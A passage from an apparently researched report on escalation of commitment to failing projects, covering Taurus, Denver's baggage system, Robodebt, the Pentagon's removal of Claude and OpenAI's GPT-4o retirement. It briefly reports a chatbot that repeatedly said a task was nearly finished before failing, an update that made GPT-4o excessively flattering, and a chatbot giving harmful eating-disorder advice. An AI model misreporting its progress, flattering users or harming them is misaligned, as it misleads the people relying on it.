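Rawlins then asked Coopers & Lybrand for a second opinion. A Coopers partner had been overseeing Taurus, and Rawlins expected the board to dismiss Andersen's findings unless Coopers agreed with them. Coopers largely agreed. Meanwhile, Rawlins had staff work out how the Exchange would manage without Taurus, and concluded that the existing system was good enough until the Exchange could build a simpler replacement. Rawlins also offered to take the blame, so that the board could cancel the project without condemning itself.

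Much of this account comes from Rawlins, who had already planned to leave the Exchange at the end of 1993, so the resignation was less of a sacrifice than it might seem. The four phases describe the work that an exit involves, but it is hard to tell how useful they are as a guide. Both cases ended in an exit, and Montealegre and Keil did not compare them with projects that continued after managers had taken the same steps, so the phases do not show which steps make an exit more likely.

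### What starts a turnaround

Keil and Robey interviewed 42 information systems auditors about troubled software projects and asked how important twelve factors from earlier research had been in turning the projects around. No factor worked every time. In most cases senior managers, internal auditors or external consultants had started the turnaround, though the auditors interviewed may have given their own profession too much credit. Organizations changed how much they were spending on the project and made better use of the people and money it already had.

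Pan, Pan and Newman (2009), in *Managing information technology project escalation and de-escalation*, argue that fixed phases may not suit smaller projects, which can be more chaotic. They explain both escalation and de-escalation as shifts in the balance between forces that encourage people to continue and forces that discourage them. A project can run steadily until an event upsets this balance.

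In May 2001 a British utility company started a £1 million project to shorten the telephone queues at its call center by installing a system that would call customers back. Staff soon found that the system put repeat callers in the queue several times. If somebody else answered the return call, the customer had to start again. The call center's manager and assistant manager left, followed by the director who had championed the project, and work stopped for two months.

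Top management then appointed replacements and added £500,000. An IT manager recalled three reasons: the money already spent, the appeal of finally finishing, and the wish to show the public and the regulator that the company was acting. In April 2002 a consultant helped survey the results. Queues had fallen by only 5 percent, but the consultant recommended buying extra features and predicted a fall of 20 percent. The head of the company approved another £250,000 without going through the budget committee.

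That summer the queues almost disappeared. The company had made its bills easier to understand and coordinated their timing with the call center. It had also lost 5 percent of its customers. Around the same time, a leaking sewer killed most of the stock at a fish farm after the callback system delayed the response to an emergency call. In August 2002, just after successful trials, the company abandoned the system, on which it had spent £1.75 million.

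The company had a budget committee and had tried new managers and an outside consultant, but none of these stopped the project. It ended when the problem it was supposed to solve went away, mostly for reasons other than the project itself. This is one small case, and Pan and colleagues identified the forces on each side after they knew the outcome. With enough forces to choose from, their theory could explain almost any ending. The case is still good evidence that common remedies can fail when the most powerful person wants to continue.

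### Two experiments that compared remedies

Simonson and Staw gave people who had made a losing investment one of several kinds of help before they decided whether to invest more. The three most effective were making a bad outcome less threatening, setting minimum targets in advance and changing policy if the investment missed them, and telling people that others would judge how they made the decision, not how it turned out. Holding people accountable for the outcome made them more committed. Asking them to write down the advantages and disadvantages of each option was less effective than the best three, which suggests that general advice to think carefully is not enough.

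The results on accountability are now doubtful. In 2021, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues repeated that part of the study with materials as close as possible to the original and did not get the same result. They then ran a second experiment with stronger forms of accountability, but the replication failed overall. They did not test minimum targets or less threatening outcomes.

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) studied senior executives instead of students. The executives had to decide whether to withdraw a failing new product, and they showed a strong bias toward keeping it. Of the five decision aids tested, two worked best. One was having executives commit at launch to a stopping rule that was already fixed, and the other was bringing in a new person to make the final decision. Better information did not help much, and neither did asking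 executives to commit at launch to a stopping rule of their own.

### Stopping rules and staged funding

A stopping rule should work because people choose the threshold before they have a failing project to defend. If they later want to continue, they have to break the rule openly. Both experiments support this idea, but Boulding and colleagues found that the source of the rule matters, perhaps because people feel free to reinterpret a rule they wrote themselves. The experiment does not establish that explanation. An organization can guard against this by having someone outside the project set the threshold.

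Staged funding gives a project only enough money to reach the next review. Managers have to ask for more, so the project does not continue by default, and the organization keeps the option to stop at each review. The method also works for payments to suppliers. Under Denver's 1994 agreement, BAE would receive half of the $35 million when the airport opened, if the modified system was operating, and the rest when the work was substantially complete.

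Neither experiment is known to have tested staged funding, and the utility company shows how it can go wrong. The company approved £1 million, then £500,000, then £250,000, and nobody considered the final request a large sum. Reviewers should therefore see the total spent and the total still needed along with the amount for the next stage. The total spent is useful only for judging whether the latest estimate is believable.

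### New decision-makers and independent audits

Having someone other than the person who started a project review it is mainly a remedy for self-justification. The executives in Boulding and colleagues' experiment responded well to this change. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested it in a working organization and found only conditional support, and new managers at the utility company carried on with the old plan.

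One difference is that the newcomer in the experiment only had to decide once whether to stop, while the utility company's new managers had inherited a project to run, and the head of the company felt personally responsible for seeing it through. A company that replaces the project manager but leaves the final decision with the original sponsor has not really separated backing the project from deciding whether to stop it.

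An independent audit provides evidence from someone with no stake in the project, and it lets executives raise doubts they might not want to express as their own. In Denver and at the London Stock Exchange, outside reports mattered mainly because they helped leaders persuade other people. Webb could point to Logplan's recommendation, and Rawlins could show the board that two firms agreed.

Auditors are not always as independent as they seem. Coopers & Lybrand reviewed Taurus in August 1991, although one of its own partners oversaw the project. It concluded that Taurus was still feasible but could not be completed before April 1993. At the utility company, the consultant worked with the project manager on the business case for more money. Better information also did not help in the executives' experiment, which is another reason not to expect too much from an audit report by itself.

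### Lower penalties and a visible alternative

Making a bad outcome less threatening was one of the best remedies for escalation in Simonson and Staw's experiment, but Dunegan and colleagues studied a working organization and found no support for reducing the risk of failure as a remedy. The two studies may not conflict, since a project's chance of failing can fall while the penalty for failure stays the same.

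In practice, leaders often lower the penalty by managing appearances. Denver's officials called the replacement temporary, while Rawlins took the blame for the Exchange's board. These tactics got both organizations out of their failing projects but made it harder to learn from the failures. An organization that blames its supplier for everything has little reason to ask why it ignored its own consultants. A better approach is to protect people who report a failing project early, but not those who hide one. Removing every penalty would give people less reason to be careful about which projects they start.

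When decision-makers can see an alternative, they ask which option is better instead of whether to give up. In the experiment by Keil, Truex and Mixon, people who had an alternative were less likely to continue a troubled project. In real projects the alternative also needs to be ready. Rawlins could cancel Taurus at once because the Exchange's old system still worked, but Denver had to build its fallback first.

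Organizations can also compare a failing project with other uses of the same money and staff. *Early termination of failing projects* (Meyer, 2012) describes a model of portfolio management in which managers should regularly review current and proposed projects together and drop the weaker ones. Meyer calls the model idealistic and doubts that many organizations follow it exactly. Researchers have rarely tested this kind of choice. Most experiments present a single project at a single point in time, often to people who do not manage projects.

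### How stopping rules fail in practice

The most common way around a threshold is to change it. CMCrossroads' *Good Money After Bad*, an article for software developers, warns about projects that pass a decision point without fully meeting its criteria. Denver extended BAE's deadline from October to December 1993 through a no-cost contract change, so the system was no longer officially late, but the city did not change what it was building or how.

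Changing a threshold is sometimes justified. In November 1994 Denver formally cut the required speed from 65 bags a minute to 30 as part of a smaller plan, while it was building another system to carry most of the bags. Webb was also right to drop the condition that the automated system had to work before the airport opened, because that condition had made everything else wait for the project most likely to fail. An organization could tell justified changes from mistakes by treating any request to relax a threshold as a request for new funding, and asking whether it would approve the revised project if it were proposed today.

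Reviews can also fail because the reviewer can only make recommendations. In 1990, experts hired by Denver advised against an automated system. The city followed their advice for less than a year, then chose an automated system anyway. The utility company's budget committee had no influence over the last £250,000 because the head of the company did not consult it.

Reviewers also sometimes judge whether a project should have been approved when the question is whether to finish it. In 2009 an investigating committee found that Amsterdam's council should never have approved a new metro line, which was heading for an overrun of more than 100 percent. Meyer presents the decision to continue building it as an example of persistence despite the evidence. But under the forward-looking rule, the committee's finding does not settle whether the line was still worth finishing.

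A reviewer who relies on a project's own data may not notice that the project has crossed the threshold. In early 1994, reports about Denver's baggage tests were favorable, but Westword calculated a success rate of only about 25 percent. Reviewers can protect themselves by running their own tests or choosing the test cases, but they still have to decide whom to believe when forecasts conflict. In August 1993, a city engineer predicted that testing would probably not finish until the end of January. BAE wrote in September that it would finish in December, and in October the city adopted BAE's date for the contract.

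### The risk of stopping too early

A rule that stops every doubtful project will also stop some that would have succeeded. Suppose an organization reviews 100 troubled projects. Each needs another $25 million to finish, and 40 would produce a working system while 60 would produce nothing. The organization cannot tell in advance which will succeed, but its reviewers score each project, and it can choose how bad a score must be to stop one. The last two columns show the total value of finishing the remaining projects, in millions of dollars, depending on what a working system is worth.

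| Rule | Failing projects stopped (of 60) | Good projects stopped (of 40) | Total value if a working system is worth 50 | Total value if a working system is worth 125 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stop none | 0 | 0 | −500 | 2,500 |
| Lenient | 30 | 4 | 150 | 2,850 |
| Moderate | 48 | 10 | 450 | 2,700 |
| Strict | 57 | 28 | 225 | 1,125 |
| Stop all | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

If a working system is worth $50 million, the moderate rule is best. The strict rule stops nine more failing projects but also 18 more good ones, which halves the total value. If a working system is worth $125 million, the lenient rule is best, and the organization would do much better with no rule than with the strict one.

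Better evidence can help more than a different threshold. If reviewers could stop 54 failing projects and only four good ones, the total value in the first case would rise to $750 million, before subtracting the cost of the extra testing.

The experiments on remedies provide little evidence about whether those remedies also lead people to abandon projects worth finishing. Boulding and colleagues gave executives a failing product, so stopping it was the right answer. Simonson and Staw measured how much people committed to a losing course. A remedy that made people abandon everything would have scored very well in either study. To find out whether a remedy improves judgment, researchers would also have to test it on troubled projects that are worth finishing and check whether people still finish them.

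Organizations have the same gap in their own records, because they eventually learn which continued projects failed but rarely find out whether a cancelled one would have worked. A manager who applies the strict rule will see 12 of the 15 surviving projects succeed, but may never learn that 28 of the projects the rule stopped would have succeeded too.

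## What happened when organizations removed automated and AI systems

Most of the evidence so far concerns conventional software, but researchers have also begun to collect cases in which organizations stopped using automated decision systems or AI, or came under pressure to stop. Three of these collections give some idea of why organizations stop and who makes them.

### Why organizations say they stop

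In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched a public database of 2,109 incidents and controversies involving AI and other algorithms. They found 91 cases, about 4 percent, in which an organization had abandoned an AI system. In 77 of them (85 percent), the system was already in use.

The 4 percent is not a removal rate, because an incident can be a single mistake that gives no good reason to drop the system. The researchers found their cases by searching the database's notes on each organization's response for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal", so they may have missed removals described in other words.

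The same researchers surveyed people who build or oversee AI systems and got 28 usable responses. The respondents described 12 systems that their organizations had abandoned and five that their organizations had continued against the respondent's judgment. The table lists the reasons for abandoning the 12 systems and, in the last column, the respondents' reasons for wanting to stop the other five. A case can have several reasons.

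| Reason | Public cases, abandoned (91) | Survey, abandoned (12) | Survey, continued (5) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ethical concerns, such as bias or privacy | 81 | 3 | 0 |
| Feedback or protest from users, staff or the public | 45 | 6 | 2 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 | 1 | 0 |
| Problems in building or testing the system | 23 | 11 | 3 |
| Organizational reasons, such as changed priorities | 10 | 8 | 1 |
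| Shortage of money, staff or time | 4 | 6 | 3 |

(The article's text gives slightly different totals for four of the public figures.)

Ethics appears to be the main reason for abandoning AI in the public cases but a minor one in the survey. Much of the difference probably comes from who reports the cases. Journalists and campaigners write about harm and rarely see a company's budget, while developers know the budget and often drop a system before it can harm anyone. Organizations may also prefer to give a practical reason. Critics attacked Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, for producing misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it.

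The five systems that were continued are the closest these collections come to a direct record of escalation. One was meant to extract details from leases. The respondent warned the client that the system would produce made-up information, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first." The others were meant to summarize political news, predict software bugs, manage security vulnerabilities and detect disease outbreaks. None of the five respondents cited ethical or legal concerns. They mostly thought the system had technical problems or the organization lacked the resources to build it properly.

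Five cases are too few to show how common this is, and each rests on one person's judgment, as in Keil and colleagues' survey of auditors. The client may have had good reasons for wanting AI in the lease system. But most respondents said their organization had followed no particular process for deciding whether to go ahead. Without one, a person who thinks a project should stop has no agreed standard to appeal to.

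Some of the abandoned projects also went on longer than necessary. Two lacked reliable data to check the system's answers against. A team can notice this problem before it builds anything, but these teams did not give up until they were training their models.

### Removal by choice and by court order

Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful. By the time they wrote, organizations had abandoned 24 of the systems and were still using the other 16. The researchers counted a product as abandoned if even one customer had dropped it, so these figures overstate the campaigns' success. One of the 24 was PredPol, a program for predicting where crime will happen. Palo Alto gave it up, but dozens of other American cities had contracts for it.

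Most of the organizations that abandoned a system were not forced to by a court or law, but many acted under heavy public pressure. Two weeks after a critical Associated Press story, Oregon's human services department decided to drop a tool for predicting child maltreatment that it had spent four years piloting. When a user reported that a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association had given harmful advice, an executive accused the user of lying. The executive retracted the accusation after an outcry, and the association withdrew the chatbot.

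Removal took years when a court or regulator had to force it. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that many disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. State officials resisted calls to turn the algorithm off and used it for three years, until a state court ruled against it. In a similar case in Idaho, the recipients' lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice before getting a settlement.

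Slow legal procedure explains only part of the difference. Cases reach court when the organization is determined to keep its system, so they would probably have taken longer than average anyway.

Johnson and colleagues also found that some systems were much easier to remove than others. Organizations could switch off a chatbot that nothing else depended on, but when courts ruled against algorithms that decided who received care, officials had to rush to train human assessors. The researchers therefore suggest that organizations plan and budget for a fallback while the system is still running. Consumer products were also removed faster than systems that governments used on people who might not know about them and so could not complain.

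Many organizations tried to repair a system before giving it up, and some repairs were substantial. After independent researchers found flaws in a sepsis prediction program used by several hundred American hospitals, its maker, Epic, released a new version with different inputs and a different definition of what it was predicting, which counts as de-escalation. But a repair cannot satisfy critics who object to a system's purpose, such as tenants who do not want their landlord to scan their faces, however accurately.

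The third collection, *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), covers only governments. It lists 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. The researchers classed 18 of these cases as pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition. Governments had already put 31 of the other 43 systems into use.

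The most common factor in the cancellations was officials' doubts about whether the system worked, which played a part in about half of the 61 cases. Criticism or protest from civil society was a factor in 26 cases, critical media coverage in 24 and legal action in 19. Officials' concerns about privacy, fairness or bias were a factor in only 13. Among the 31 systems already in use, 18 ended as a result of a government review or legal challenge, and 17 cancellations involved critical media coverage. So even when officials had doubts, they often acted only when people outside the agency were also scrutinizing the system.

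### What the collections leave out

These collections rarely include systems that organizations kept or dropped without publicity. Redden and colleagues point out that governments have no registers of the automated systems they use, so researchers have to rely on news reports, published documents and experts who know of a case.

Suppose 200 harmful systems are in use and journalists write about 50 of them. Organizations remove 30 of those 50, but only 15 of the other 150. A researcher working from news reports would conclude that organizations remove 60 percent of harmful systems, when the true figure is 22.5 percent. If organizations had instead removed 120 of the 150 unreported systems, the true figure would be 75 percent. Researchers cannot tell from the published cases which scenario is closer to reality, and in both scenarios those cases make publicity seem more important than it is.

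The three collections also overlap, so when they agree, it is partly because they describe the same events. The databases that Johnson and colleagues searched include the one Chappidi and Singh used, and PredPol appears in two of the three collections.

A system may stay in use elsewhere or be revived after an organization drops it. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica and kept selling it. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued to run them in Pittsburgh. In the survey, many respondents expected their organizations to return to the abandoned project, for example if they had "more time."

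Most organizations in Johnson and colleagues' cases did not reconsider the decisions they had made with the abandoned systems. British exam boards were an exception. After protests, they withdrew all the grades that an algorithm had assigned and replaced them with grades based on teachers' assessments.

### Robodebt: how the scheme worked

The collections contain little information about what happens inside an organization between the first warning and the system's removal. The best record is of Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, which a royal commission and an anti-corruption agency have investigated.

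Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. The Department of Human Services took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that average with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to either show that they had not underreported their income or repay part of their benefits, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

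This goes wrong when income is uneven. Suppose someone is unemployed for the first half of the year and correctly reports no income, then finds a job and earns A$26,000 in the second half. Averaged over the whole year, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would calculate that the person had A$13,000 in unreported income while receiving benefits.

The department knew about the problem before the scheme started. In 2014 it found that just over 95 percent of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from those it calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the royal commission's findings. Officials had previously averaged people's income only occasionally, usually with the person's agreement and other supporting evidence.

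### Robodebt: the warnings

LSJ, an Australian law journal, reports that the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, received legal advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation." In January 2015 the department told Human Services that the law would have to change first. Human Services responded by removing the references to averaging from its brief to the minister.

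The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging either, and stated that the way the government assessed income would not change. The committee approved the scheme, which was expected to save about A$1 billion. In 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the proposal was being prepared, which goes well beyond withholding bad news (the mum effect).

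By the end of 2016 the press and the public were criticizing the Robodebt scheme for raising false debts. In January 2017 a public service union told the head of the Department of Human Services that employees were seeing debts with no proof behind them. The department paused the scheme that month, but only to improve it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) considered that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point, because it had become apparent that it was unfair and probably illegal.

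An independent review by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, then made matters worse by concluding in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The royal commission found that the ombudsman had received the 2014 legal advice together with newer advice, which was wrong and which a lawyer had written under pressure. Officials had also withheld the instructions that showed what the 2014 advice was about. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, who included Scott Morrison, the minister in 2015 and later prime minister.

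The government also hired the consultancy PwC to help with parts of the scheme that were not working. PwC prepared a critical report, but the department never took delivery of it.

### Robodebt: what kept it running and what ended it

The expected savings are the clearest reason the scheme began. The Attorney-General's Department's summary describes officials under intense pressure to find money and a feeling that they should "just get it done." But the savings cannot fully explain why the scheme continued. The department running it had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size, and the online system failed so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer questions. Once it was clear that the scheme would never save as much as the government had promised, continuing it was escalation and not just a harsh policy.

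Switching costs explain very little of the delay. Unlike the Post Office with Horizon, the government didn't need a new system first; it only had to stop raising debts from averages alone. But stopping would have meant admitting that earlier debts might be unlawful, and every new debt added to the amount the government might have to repay.

Ministers had also defended the scheme in public. In early 2017 the office of Alan Tudge, the responsible minister, gave the press information about a person who had complained. The royal commission called this an abuse of power. Fewer people told their stories to the media afterwards, according to North Coast Voices, a blog that reproduces long passages of the commission's report.

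In 2019 a later minister, Stuart Robert, claimed that 99.2 percent of the debts were correct, although he held a "strong personal view" that averaging produced wrong debts. The commission could reproduce a figure this high only by counting every debt as correct unless a tribunal had changed it. The department's own reviews had changed about 16 percent of debts. This method also counted people who did not appeal as owing the money, so making debts harder to challenge would make the scheme look more accurate.

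A recipient's court case finally led the government to seek legal advice, because it needed to know whether it would lose. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. In November the government decided to stop raising debts from averages alone. Robert told reporters in 2023 that he had "worked hard to get the legal advice and close down" the scheme, the Goulburn Post reports, but the royal commission concluded that Renee Leon, the head of the department, had acted before he did.

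Leon had already questioned in 2018 whether the scheme was lawful, and had not run the department when it was designed. This fits the idea that newcomers find it easier to stop a failing course of action, but the court case was putting pressure on everyone by then, so it is hard to say how much Leon's position mattered.

The scheme ended five years after the first legal advice and almost three years after it should have stopped, in the royal commission's view. By then the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). It agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

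There is little evidence of a sunk-cost effect here. Officials protected promised savings, ministers' positions and in some cases themselves, partly by deceiving the people who were supposed to check their work. The complexity of the technology does not excuse the delay, since anyone with a few payslips could have found the error.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In 2026 the US Defense Department removed Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, on its leaders' orders and not because the model had failed. In February, Claude was the only AI model available on the military's classified systems. A senior official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

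*Anthropic Blacklisted, OpenAI Welcomed* (Harvey, 2026) reports that, in a dispute over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon formally gave the company that designation in early March, which could also force contractors to give up Claude. The Pentagon had 180 days to remove Claude.

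Claude was part of Maven, a system that the data company Palantir built to help the military choose and rank targets. The military was using Maven in its campaign in Iran and kept Claude running there while it waited for a replacement, according to sources cited by the journalist McNamee.

A Pentagon technologist told the Air Force Times (2026) in March that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were using it to build workflows (series of automated tasks). Developers were frustrated that they would lose the agents they had created to sift through large amounts of data. There were also warnings that recertifying systems with a different model could take 12 to 18 months.

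The move went faster than that. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that the department had completed about 90 percent of it by September and expected to have all its classified work off Anthropic's models by October. Courts issued conflicting rulings on the blacklisting, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), but in late September Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that an appeals court had ruled in the Pentagon's favor.

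On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools and had moved the intelligence analysis it did with Claude in Maven to other models (Spanish-language version in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). According to a Korean summary of the BBC's report (정, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 2026), the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but missed that date because Claude was built into several systems. The removal took about seven months, roughly five weeks longer than planned.

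### What an ordered removal can show

The Pentagon case is useful evidence about dependence. During a war, the Pentagon removed a model that its staff liked and that was built into important systems, and the removal took well under the 12 to 18 months some had predicted. That estimate may have come partly from people who wanted to keep Claude.

The estimate may also have been reasonable for an ordinary replacement. The Pentagon put this one on a fast track, which probably meant taking staff away from other work, and three rival models were already available on its unclassified systems. It has not published a comparison of the work before and after the change. If the new models do the work less well, or if the department accepted weaker testing to save time, judging the replacement by its speed alone would overstate its success.

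The resistance is hard to interpret because some of the delay was a bet on a settlement. In February both sides said they might still reach an agreement, and in March contractors were considering whether to switch quickly or wind down in a way that would let them return to Claude. Suppose a contractor would have to spend $10 million to rebuild its software and saw a 30 percent chance that the dispute would end before the deadline. Waiting would save it $3 million on average, and would be the better choice unless the later rush cost more than that. A contractor who delayed for this reason was using option value sensibly, but would have looked the same from outside as a developer who delayed to keep a favorite tool.

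The case provides almost no evidence about whether organizations can admit failure, because nobody at the Pentagon had to say that Claude did not work or that choosing it had been a mistake. The leaders who ordered the removal could blame the supplier, and giving in would have embarrassed them more than going ahead. At Robodebt, the people with the power to stop the program had the most to lose by stopping it. The Pentagon's leaders had already publicly committed to removing Claude, so the usual pressure to keep a commitment favored removal.

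### The return of GPT-4o

Customers, rather than staff, resisted when OpenAI tried to withdraw an older model. On August 7, 2025, the company released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's main model, from the list users could choose from. Many users objected. Some preferred the way GPT-4o wrote, and others said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that paying subscribers would get it back, and they did within days.

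That April, OpenAI had released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and had easily withdrawn it within days. The company could go straight back to the previous version, and users had had little time to get used to the new one.

OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o in August was not escalation in the usual sense. The company had withdrawn the model to simplify its product, not because it had decided the model was harmful. Restoring it cost little and kept paying customers happy. The users who complained were not necessarily showing status quo bias, since people who prefer an old model do lose something when it is withdrawn. But their attachment was not evidence that the model was good for them, and OpenAI had only their complaints to go on when it reversed its decision.

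Johnson and colleagues found that organizations removed consumer products faster than other systems because users could see the products and protest. The same visibility helped users get GPT-4o back.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Some users protested again, but this time the company did not reverse its decision. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. Most of the others had moved to newer models in the six months since the first attempt to retire it, while GPT-4o was still available.

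## How these biases would shape a decision to remove a harmful AI system

No known experiment or survey has tested how managers decide whether to remove a harmful AI system. Predictions about that decision are inferred from research on other projects and systems, with support from a few documented removals. There is more direct evidence on the narrower question of how AI models behave when asked whether to continue a failing course of action.

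### An invented removal decision

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI system to sort patients by urgency. All amounts are in millions of dollars. The system saves staff time worth 1.0 a month, but it ranks some urgent patients too low, and the delays do 1.4 a month of harm. Removing it costs 6, mostly for retraining staff and rebuilding the software around it. After six months, a harmless substitute starts to bring in 0.8 a month. Over 24 months, the two choices are worth

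keeping: 24 × (1.0 − 1.4) = −9.6

removing: 18 × 0.8 − 6 = +8.4

The group should remove the system, but either of two mistakes would reverse the decision:

| What the manager looks at | Keeping | Removing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actual harm, 24 months | −9.6 | +8.4 |
| Harm reported as 0.5 a month, 24 months | +12.0 | +8.4 |
| Actual harm, first six months only | −2.4 | −6.0 |

The two choices are equal when the harm is 0.65 a month, so a report would have to leave out only a little more than half of the harm to make keeping the system look better.

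Most of the cost of removing the system comes at the start, so removal looks worse than it is to someone who considers only the next few months. A manager who looks more than nine months ahead will see that removal is better, but one who is halfway through an annual budget, or expects to change jobs in six months, may not look that far.

The group may also bear only part of the harm, since much of it falls on patients. If its share is less than about 46 percent, keeping the system will look better in its own accounts, even if every figure in them is correct.

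### Money spent on the model and work built around it

A hospital group that rents an AI model by the month has little money invested in it, so the sunk-cost effect of the purchase should be weaker than for software that took years to build. This does not apply to a company that trained its own model. The hospital group's larger investment is the work its staff do to write instructions for the model, connect it to patient records and learn which of its answers to distrust. Experiments on past effort have given mixed results, so this work may or may not make people persist as past spending can.

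The work also creates real switching costs, which belong in the decision, but a manager can easily count them twice. Suppose staff have already put 8 into these workflows, and the 6 for removal includes rebuilding the parts the group still needs. If the harm were 0.9 a month, keeping the system would be worth 2.4 and removing it 8.4. A manager who also subtracted the 8 already spent from the value of removal would get only 0.4 and keep the system.

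People who depend on an AI tool may tolerate its mistakes. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) found that even consequential errors did not significantly change how people used AI if they felt it made them more capable. One woman's chatbot failed ten hours before a meeting with investors, after confirming several times that the task was nearly finished. She still felt that AI had taken her from 60 percent of her potential to more than 80 percent.

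She may have been right that the tool was worth its failures, since she both benefited from it and bore the risk. Hospital staff who like the sorting system get the benefit while patients bear much of the harm, so staff satisfaction is a poor guide to whether to keep it. These staff could also slow its removal, as some Pentagon staff reportedly did with Claude.

This attachment takes time to form. In one organization described by MIT Sloan, more than 80 percent of the employees involved in AI innovation eventually disengaged, leaving only three organization-wide AI tools in use. Status quo bias probably favors an AI tool only once it is part of people's daily work, because until then the default is usually not to use it.

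### A next version that is always coming

The completion effect should not apply to a system that is already installed, but AI suppliers can recreate it by promising that the next version will fix the problem. Managers who hear this promise repeatedly are in much the same position as managers of software that is always reported to be 90 percent complete.

Waiting can still make sense. Suppose the supplier promises a version in three months that will cut the harm from 1.4 to 0.2 a month. If the supplier delivers, waiting is worth 15.6 over the 24 months. If it doesn't, and the group then removes the system, waiting is worth 4.8. Removing the system now is worth 8.4, so the group should wait only if the chance that the supplier will deliver is more than one in three.

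If the first new version fails and the supplier repeats its promise, the required chance is still one in three, but the group now has reason to trust the supplier less. If it waits for four versions in vain and then removes the system, it ends up with −6 instead of +8.4.

Waiting is more reasonable with AI than with a stalled software project, because new versions arrive and are usually more capable. However, a model can improve overall and still rank the same patients too low. A new version also lets the system's defenders dismiss earlier evidence as out of date. The group can guard against this by running every version on the same set of past cases.

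### Harm that is rare, statistical or disputed

An AI system can do harm that is much harder to see than Robodebt's arithmetic error, so an organization may keep the system without anyone lying.

Some harm comes from rare incidents. Suppose the 1.4 of harm a month is an average, and each month there is a 10 percent chance of a serious incident that does 14 of harm. The hospital group then has a 53 percent chance of seeing no incident in the first six months and a 28 percent chance of seeing none in a year. Until the first incident, a manager could truthfully report that the system had done no harm.

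Other harm shows up only in statistics. If the system ranks 3 percent of urgent patients too low and nurses would have ranked 2 percent too low, the difference is one urgent patient in a hundred, which no nurse or doctor would notice. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the group would need to check about 3,800 urgent cases handled by the system and as many handled by nurses.

Doctors may also disagree about whether a patient should have been seen sooner. Such disputes make feedback ambiguous, which should make escalation more likely. Patients may never learn why they waited, so they may not know to complain.

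An AI system is at least easy to test, because the group can run it on thousands of old cases overnight, which it could never ask nurses to do. Whether AI makes harm easier or harder to detect therefore depends largely on whether someone is assigned to look for it.

Finding the harm may create a new reason to keep quiet. Because one system has ranked every patient in the same way, admitting a fault in one case casts doubt on thousands of others. The Post Office and the Australian government both had this problem, and AI probably makes it worse when it handles more decisions.

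### The executive who championed the system

If the executive who pushed for an AI system also judges its results, self-justification and career incentives both favor keeping it. This agency problem may be worse with AI, because the executive's team often chooses how to measure success and few others in the organization can check the team's work.

Emergn's *New global research finds organizations keep funding AI and transformation work* (2026) reports a survey of 700 senior leaders, who estimated that the average large organization loses 2.4 percent of its annual revenue by not stopping failing AI and transformation projects sooner. Emergn attributes this to politics, sunk costs and a reluctance to admit failure. It is a consultancy with an interest in the problem, and its figure combines AI with other projects, so the survey is better evidence that leaders recognize the behavior than of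 its cost.

CIO Dive, reporting on the same survey, adds that one in ten organizations has no formal oversight of these projects. It also quotes Christopher Panneck of the accounting firm KPMG, who thinks people decide more pragmatically whether to stop when they are "tied to outcomes." Simonson and Staw's experiment suggested the opposite, but that result did not replicate, so neither view has firm support.

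Renting a model from a supplier may lessen the problem because, as Park found, people report faults more readily when they can blame a vendor. An executive who can blame the supplier has less to lose by removing the model than one whose own staff built it.

### Whether AI models escalate too

An organization might ask an AI model whether to continue a failing project, or leave an AI agent to run one. In 2025, Barkett and colleagues studied this in 6,500 trials with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed.

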